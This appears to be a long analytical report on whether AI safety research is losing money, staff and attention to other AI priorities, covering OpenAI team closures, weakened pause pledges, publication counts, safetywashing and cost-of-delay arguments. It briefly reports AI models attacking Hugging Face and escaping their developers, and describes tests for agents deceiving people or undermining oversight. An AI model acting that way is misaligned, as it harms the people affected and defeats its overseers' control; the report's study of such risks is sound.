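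Zaremba promised in June to make the resilience grants public "soon". In October the AI resilience link on the OpenAI Foundation home page still led to his June essay, and none of the foundation's ten latest posts named the recipients. This delay is the closest thing to evidence that the health work has moved ahead of safety inside the foundation, but it is weak evidence because a funder may have good reasons to say little about grants for biosecurity and cyber-defence, and SecureBio announced its own grant.

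## What has happened to safety research inside AI companies and universities?

Foundations fund only part of the field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers, who can study unreleased models and use more chips than almost any university could afford. Since 2023, OpenAI has closed or merged several safety teams, and four leading companies have weakened their promises about when they would stop development. Competition and the pursuit of revenue explain most of these changes. Over the same period, companies have let more outsiders test their models, and universities have published many more safety papers.

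### Teams that OpenAI closed or merged

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20%. Managers set compute budgets each quarter, researchers could ask for extra chips in between, and executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests.

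The promise was too vague for anyone to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the compute at the end.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the 20% of its compute that it pledged in 2023 would soon have become a small share of its total. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 total.

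After Leike left, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. Such testing is easier to justify to a company with a product to release, but it doesn't replace Superalignment's work, because tests of today's models may not reveal how to control much more capable ones.

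Platformer reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so closing it probably did little to reduce technical safety research.

OpenAI's July 2026 changes affected more of the technical work. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke's work had included alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in under two years.

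Then the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They differ on whether that still amounts to a preparedness team.

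Merging safety with research may help safety, because researchers who sit beside the people training a model may learn about problems earlier and find it easier to get chips. Superalignment was a separate team with a famous leader, Sutskever, but that didn't protect it once he had lost his influence. But someone who runs both research and safety has to choose between them when they conflict, and there may be nobody senior left to argue for safety alone.

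### What the researchers blamed

When Leike resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In November 2023, Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said compute became harder to get after that; another said the shortage had been there from the start. So office politics may have made the shortage worse, but products were already competing for the chips.

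Later complaints were also mostly about commercial pressure. Scripps News reported two resignations in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its reported plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought would give the company a reason to manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions.

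In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns.

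None of these people blamed a health, science or education project. That is only weak evidence that social-benefit work hasn't displaced safety research, because a researcher who resigns in protest can more easily blame advertising than a team looking for cancer drugs. The quarterly compute budgets that Kahn's sources described would be better evidence. They would show whether a company had moved chips from an alignment team to a drug-discovery team, but companies don't publish them.

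Commerce is the more likely cause because of its size. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve around a billion users and half for research and training. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates that its compute spending is quadrupling each year. At that rate, even if Anthropic tripled its spending on compute for safety research every year, safety research's share of compute spending would still fall by a quarter each year.

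### Weaker promises

Several companies once said they would pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The best comparison of such promises is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

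| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. A company that pauses alone loses customers, and the danger may remain if its rivals carry on. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since supported the option of a joint pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

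The fall in grades is weaker evidence than the lost pledges. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to this edition, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its behaviour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. It also quotes Mistral's objection that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify, since customers can add their own safety controls.

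The grades also don't measure spending, so a company could hire 100 safety researchers and still get a C for its policies. They don't cover OpenAI's reorganisation either, because the reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June. The reviewers' most serious finding about staff is that they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If they are right, xAI had very little safety research for a health project to displace.

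### Outsiders inside the companies

While these promises weakened, companies gave outside testers more access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. These are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and they may reveal plans that don't appear in the answer.

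OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine human oversight, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers now rank OpenAI first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, partly because of OpenAI's outside testing.

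But the companies still control what outsiders can publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, which helps, but readers can't know what the report would have contained without those terms.

The dismissals in October raised a related worry that OpenAI's staff might now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions, which would make access to the models less useful. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in August. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI did not say exactly which information the three had mishandled.

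Companies also fund outside safety research, including through gifts to Britain's Alignment Project and Anthropic's fellowship for people starting out in the field. These sums are tiny compared with a $10 billion quarterly compute bill, but some of the people trained with this money may later work at universities or nonprofits, where no company can reassign them.

### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the fullest survey of company safety papers, though it is now two years old. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, each assigned to the category that fitted it best. Better ways of learning from human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability (the attempt to understand a model's internal workings) for 24%, robustness to unusual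 inputs for 13%, and tests for dangerous abilities for 11%.

They then asked why companies would choose these topics, and considered reputation, regulation and whether the research makes a product more useful. In the standard method of training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer, which makes a chatbot more useful as well as less offensive. Companies would therefore pay for much of the research on human feedback even if they had no interest in safety.

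Delaney and colleagues expected three other topics to progress slowly without money from governments, universities or donors. One was "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately build and study a small model that deceives people. Another was safety when many AI systems interact, and the third was designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs. Three of the 80 papers covered these topics, and none covered controlling a model that may already be working against its developers.

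These gaps mostly have commercial causes. A project on crop disease or tuberculosis competes with neither a paper on model organisms nor one on human feedback, but only the human feedback paper improves the product. The Delaney study also leaves out unpublished work, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that the study covers only research on models before release. Outsiders need usage records to study released models, and companies probably won't share those without some legal protection.

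*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) gives a cruder count, up to the end of 2025. It used a language model to judge from titles alone whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were about safety. The share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic. The author suggests, quite plausibly, that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. The count can't show which company does the most safety work, because it treats a short announcement the same as a year-long research project.

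### Safety papers at universities

Universities produce most of the published AI research, and the safety part of it has grown quickly. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. According to its *Still a drop in the bucket*, the annual number grew by 312% over that period. But AI research as a whole was growing too, and safety still made up only about 2% of it.

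*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a newer count, gives a higher share. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified nine papers from 2019 as safety research, or 0.3% of the total, and 999 from 2026, or 8.3%, before that year's NeurIPS papers were available.

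The two shares differ mainly because they measure different things. ETO defined safety very broadly but calculated its share of all AI research, and its figures stop at 2023. The conference team defined safety more narrowly and looked only at selective venues, where the biggest rise in share came between 2023 and 2024.

Much of the growth came from researchers with no visible link to the safety movement. The conference team searched the full texts of papers for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could get. They estimate that the search missed about a tenth of the links, too few to change the overall result. By this count, papers without a link rose from four in 2019 to about 800 in 2026.

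The shift toward safety research is larger than Myers's work on the NIH would suggest, but safety also became a more attractive subject once millions of people were using chatbots. Some researchers may also have started using the word "safety" in papers they would have written anyway.

Training programmes have made a difference on a smaller scale. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 of the conference papers, slightly more than the Quebec institute Mila (46) or Google DeepMind (42). Paper counts can't show how many people work on safety full-time, though, because a researcher with one safety paper and four on image generation counts the same as a specialist with one paper.

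American cuts to science could still reverse some of this growth. According to ETO's Research Almanac, the annual number of safety articles with American authors grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, while the number with Chinese authors grew by 365%. The United States still had the most, with 11,829 articles to China's 6,772, but these figures predate the current disputes over federal research budgets. Papers published in 2026 probably depended on earlier grants, so a drop might take two or three years to show up.

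The size of such a drop is hard to predict. The conference team found that Coefficient Giving had supported 120 papers and no other donor more than 10. The team tracked only safety funders, so nobody knows how many of the remaining papers depended on the National Science Foundation. If many did, the Genesis Mission could displace university safety research, because the NSF is due to help pay for the mission. This is the most likely way for a project with public benefits to take money from this research, but so far it is only a possibility.

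### How much of this is really safety research?

These counts all depend on a judgement of what safety research is, and ETO warns that no widely accepted standard exists. Some work labelled as safety research mostly improves models' general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is. It defines safetywashing as passing off improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety.

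The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescaled each test's scores to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's total on it became its capabilities score.

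Next they took scores from a set of safety tests, turned round where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer, and compared the ranking of models on each one with their ranking by capability. The comparison used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank first to fourth on capability, and the safety test ranks them the same way except that the last two change places. Two models then have a d of 1, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A correlation of 80% therefore means that the safety test puts the models in almost the same order as the ability tests do.

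| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
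| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low. About half of the safety tests they examined were strongly correlated with capability. A company could raise its score on ETHICS by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. On the tests with negative correlations, more capable models did worse, so safety research has to counteract that trend.

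Some research may be labeled as safety research because companies want to look responsible and researchers want to appeal to funders who care about safety. Another possible reason is that people tend to accept whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research.

A property with a high correlation can still be important. People need truthful models whether or not truthfulness improves with size. But the correlation suggests that research on that property would add less to what companies will achieve anyway, although a technique that makes a particular model more truthful can still be useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer tests might give different results. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without well-established tests, including transparency research, so their "half" doesn't apply to interpretability, the largest topic in the conference count.

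Halving the conference figures would therefore be wrong, but removing the doubtful categories is a fair check. The categories closest to the tests that track capability are alignment training (457 papers) and scalable oversight (164), research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Together they make up 27% of the 2,328 safety papers from all years. If the proportion was the same in 2026, leaving them out would reduce safety's share that year from 8.3% to about 6%, still around 20 times the 2019 figure.

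Relabelling could explain the whole rise only if more than 95% of the safety papers accepted in 2026 were ordinary AI research under another name. Some surely are, but not that many. Allowing for relabelling reduces the company figures more. Without the papers on human feedback, Delaney's count falls from 80 to 49, which looks rather small for two and a half years of published safety research at three of the world's leading AI companies.

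## Does concern about one kind of AI problem push out concern about another?

Researchers who study bias, privacy or working conditions often make the opposite complaint to Campos and Touzet's, that fear of a future catastrophe takes attention and money from harms that AI is causing now. These complaints surged in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. A month later, an editorial in Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender pointed instead to film studios that wanted to buy permanent rights to AI replacements of actors for a day's pay.

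### The case against safety

In *AI Safety: Necessary, but Insufficient and Possibly Problematic*, Deepak P. (2024) contrasts the enthusiasm for AI safety in late 2023 with the work academics were already doing. Governments and companies led that enthusiasm, with little involvement from universities. Computer scientists had already spent years on AI and the social good, under headings such as fairness, accountability and explainability. The ACM alone had started two conferences on these subjects in 2018 and two more in 2021.

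Deepak P. worries most about harm that nobody sees. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant for reasons related to her race. The system worked as its makers expected and nobody hacked it, so it might well be considered safe. She can complain only if the system gives reasons for its decisions, and a requirement to give them has hardly come up in the safety debate. Companies could then sell discriminatory insurance pricing or predictive policing under "a veneer of safety".

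This is a good criticism of a narrow definition of safety, but it's weak evidence of displacement, because Deepak P. gives no figures for lost money or staff. The main example of displacement is the European Union's AI Act. A 2021 draft mostly mentioned safety alongside people's health and fundamental rights, while a December 2023 press release referred to making AI itself safe. But the same sentence also included a commitment to respect fundamental rights and democracy.

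Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the safety field's "narrow focus" on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks neglects AI's effects on people's livelihoods. They cite research that found 21% fewer online posts for writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT appeared, and 17% fewer for image creation jobs after image generators did. They want support for displaced workers, royalties for artists whose work companies use to train models, and better tools for detecting AI-generated content.

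Most of these remedies would take little away from safety research, because governments pay for retraining and legislatures write copyright law. Only the detection tools need people who might otherwise work on safety projects such as a deception detector. The two agendas also overlap. Hazra and colleagues argue that when AI replaces workers, people lose some of the influence over society that comes from others needing their labour, which is also a concern about human control.

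### One pool of money and attention, or two?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument so that they could test its steps. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.) Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Its second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

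Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that concern about one kind of AI problem pushes out concern about another. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than warnings of doom. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries have long dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

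Swoboda and colleagues' reply is stronger on investment than on politics. California has since passed a law on the largest AI developers, and we can't tell from Newsom signing a deepfake bill what else he might have signed if people had talked less about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do little to prevent a loss of control.

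In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who says he is mostly on the safety side, thinks only evidence can settle whether concern about one pushes out concern about the other. If the pool of money and attention for AI's effects on society is fixed, any gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But alarm about one problem may enlarge the pool. Suppose safety and ethics each start with 50 units, and alarm raises the total to 140. Even if safety takes 80, ethics gets 60, which is 10 more than before.

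Häggström cites two preliminary studies that suggest the total amount of concern can grow. Grunewald (2023) looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters on AI risk that spring, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year, though other developments in AI may have caused it. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first been exposed to safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethical problems.

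Häggström expected both camps to tell each other to be quiet, but he found that nearly all such demands came from the ethics side. He thinks much of the quarrel depends on whether existential risk from AI is real. If it is, a modest loss for AI ethics might be worth accepting, but if it isn't, money spent on it is wasted even when ethics loses nothing.

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, had already considered whether the two efforts compete for funding, researchers and media coverage. Donors who paid for research on advanced AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, were unlikely to pay for safety work that applied only to current systems, so funding was more like "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Few researchers had left one field for the other, and people who care most about social justice tend to choose different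 problems from people who care most about the far future. Krakovna was happy to give up media coverage because most articles on superintelligence were alarmist. Krakovna saw the two groups as natural allies who need progress on the same problems, such as interpretability.

The point about donors still applies to many donors who came to AI through effective altruism. It applies poorly to the OpenAI Foundation, which funds both model safety and work on AI's effects on young people through one resilience programme. The point about researchers depended on the field being tiny, and the field has grown a great deal since 2018.

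### What alarming headlines do to other worries

The best direct test of the distraction charge is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

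Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Not every study asked all three questions.

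The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
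|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

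The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, and mostly they didn't. The exception was the impact rating in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points, just short of significance at the 5% level, but the larger third study did not reproduce the fall. Its result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction is probably small.

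The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but complains that Hoes announced it with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result.

The experiments measured opinions after people had read five headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and so might the same headlines now that models have escaped from their developers. A bigger limitation is that participants could rate both worries highly, whereas a foundation with a limited budget has to choose between them. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to that choice, but the article focuses on the separate ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence that concern about one risk doesn't distract individuals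 from another, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

### Does good news make people less careful?

One way health or climate projects could weaken support for safety is by making people worry less about AI. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only good news, but their article doesn't estimate how this affected the group's worries. They have published their data, so someone else could calculate it.

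An experiment on AI and the environment comes closer to testing this. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. The negative messages increased support for regulation.

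So good news about AI did weaken support for regulation. It may not weaken support for funding safety research, though, because someone who learns that AI helps the climate may reasonably want lighter rules while worrying just as much about losing control of AI. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would have people read about a medical success and then divide a fixed budget between, say, an Alzheimer's drug search and a tool for detecting deception by AI.

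Surveys show a similar pattern but can't show what causes it. In the 2025 analysis *Understanding support for AI regulation*, 23.3% of people who strongly agreed that AI makes life easier were very concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 63.9% of those who rejected its usefulness. Hearing good news about AI may have reduced the optimists' concern, or people who worry less may be more willing to believe good news.

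Many people see both benefits and risks in AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, an article on trust in AI in China, notes that early researchers expected people who saw more benefit in a technology to see less risk, while newer studies of AI often find that people rate both highly. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 22% gave both answers.

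Campaigners could also deliberately displace concern about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A group that fears loss of control might sensibly campaign on those subjects, but the result could be a law on chatbots for teenagers that does not address loss of control.

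### The fight over the word "safety"

Part of the quarrel is about whose work counts as safety. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow an idea from psychology, that words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, and now includes single incidents and aggression at work or online. By "safety", engineers have traditionally meant freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. In AI the word now also covers new kinds of harm and milder ones, such as a chatbot's effect on someone's mood. On this account neither side can claim the original meaning, because bias and human extinction are both additions to it.

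Fearnley and Habli see advantages in the wider meaning of safety. For example, it can push developers to say exactly which harms they have guarded against. One drawback is that researchers now fight over what belongs in the field, and the outcome affects who gets funding. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the wider meaning to putting America's workplace safety agency in charge of discrimination and layoffs as well. In 2023 Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Two years later he liked the Paris declaration, which covered many of those values without calling them safety.

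In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the wide meaning. By their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject definitions that cover only catastrophes from future systems or only the methods of safety engineering. Their best argument is that the same fault can cause small harms and large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text its developers trained it on. Their definition excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, so the Alzheimer's drug search would not count.

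They also answer the worry that work on catastrophe would lose its priority. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other projects, though they suspect it wouldn't. But the benefits of a bias audit are easier to estimate than those of a deception detector, so a comparison on merit would probably favour the audit even if the detector would prevent more harm.

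Häggström objects to the common labels "near-term" for AI ethics and "long-term" for AI safety. They made sense when forecasters expected the decisive breakthrough to take decades. By 2024 many of them expected it within ten years, and he proposed dropping the labels because "long-term" is a confusing name for something that may happen this decade. The incidents of 2026 strengthen his case, because they were small examples of the loss of control that people used to consider a long-term problem.

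### What each definition does to a funding total

Definitions matter most when someone adds up the money. The table below gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for what a country's funders spend on reducing harm from AI. For simplicity, assume that only the work in the first and third rows uses engineering methods.

| Type of work | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work on catastrophic risks | 70 | 40 |
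| Theory and policy on catastrophic risks | 30 | 30 |
| Reliability and security of present systems | 60 | 90 |
| Bias, privacy and misinformation | 80 | 120 |
| Jobs and mental health | 20 | 80 |
| **Total for any harm** | 260 | 360 |
| **Total for catastrophic risks only** | 100 | 70 |
| **Total for engineering only** | 130 | 130 |

Safety funding has grown by 38% under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. If only work on catastrophic risks counts, funding has fallen by 30%, which could be the start of a safety winter. If only engineering counts, it has not changed.

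If funders really moved $30 million from alignment to, say, more reliable customer-service chatbots, the wide total hides a serious loss. But the narrow total could also show a loss that didn't happen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two teams can run similar experiments on today's models while only one describes its work as preparation for future dangers. Researchers have a good reason to drop that description when ministers dislike the subject. If enough of them did, the $30 million would move from the first row to the third without any change in the research.

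Chuzeville's figure of $220 million for 2025 covers only "strict" safety, so a later count that included bias or mental health would show a jump even if funding had not increased. Nobody could tell that jump from a real increase without reading the grants. Funders could at least list each grant as well as the total, so that readers could apply their own definitions.

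## Do safety and benefit really compete?

Even a funder who classifies every grant correctly needs to know how safety work and beneficial applications affect each other to judge whether a dollar spent on medicine should have gone to safety. Some people think caution costs lives because it postpones cures. Others think safety work brings cures sooner by making AI trustworthy, and still others think the priority is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Three philosophers have argued that safety research could make an eventual disaster worse.

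### What it costs to wait

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress decades of medical progress into a few years. If he is right, any delay will mean people die of diseases that AI would have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quantifies this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

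His simplest calculation starts from an average of 40 remaining years of life. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it also has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 figure. Bostrom calculated the first two thresholds in the table, and the other two apply his formula to smaller gains.

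| Remaining years of life with superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% |
| 60 | 33.3% |
| 45 | 11.1% |
| 41 | 2.4% |

Bostrom also asks how long a delay is worthwhile if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But in his model each person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else that year, and so of missing a launch that had an 80% chance of going well. This lowers their chance of benefiting by 2 points, which nearly cancels the gain, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's wait removes 5 points of risk and lowers the chance of benefiting by little more than 1 point, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

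The 2.5% is too high for the near future. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, a year's wait in the 20% example would lose about 0.6 points, and the best delay would be several years. The best delay also depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours an immediate launch, but it favours waiting 29 years if people discount future years of life by 3% annually.

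The most controversial assumption is that only people alive today count. Bostrom says he is exploring this view and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. His 2003 paper, which counted future generations, showed that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that his choice of ethics settles the answer before any calculation, since many living people care whether humanity continues after them. Bostrom replied that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. Others pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome, because a few powerful people might use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Häggström calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent" in *Full Speed Ahead*.

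Even people who accept Bostrom's ethics might save more lives by working on medicine directly. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then must reach patients around the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster. Such work would also reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to delay its launch by 50 years. On this reasoning, an Alzheimer's project helps safety by giving people less reason to hurry. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, similarly found that the case for accepting a high risk from AI for the sake of prosperity weakens if the economy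 can also grow in other ways.

The cost-of-delay argument is a case against slowing AI down, but it gives no reason to cut safety research. In Bostrom's model, a starting risk of 50% justifies a delay of 9.4 years if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, but only 3.9 years if it removes half. In this example, better safety research would bring the cures five and a half years sooner. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers learn most when they can study the actual system. That pause would achieve little if experienced safety researchers had already left the field.

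### Does safety help people adopt AI?

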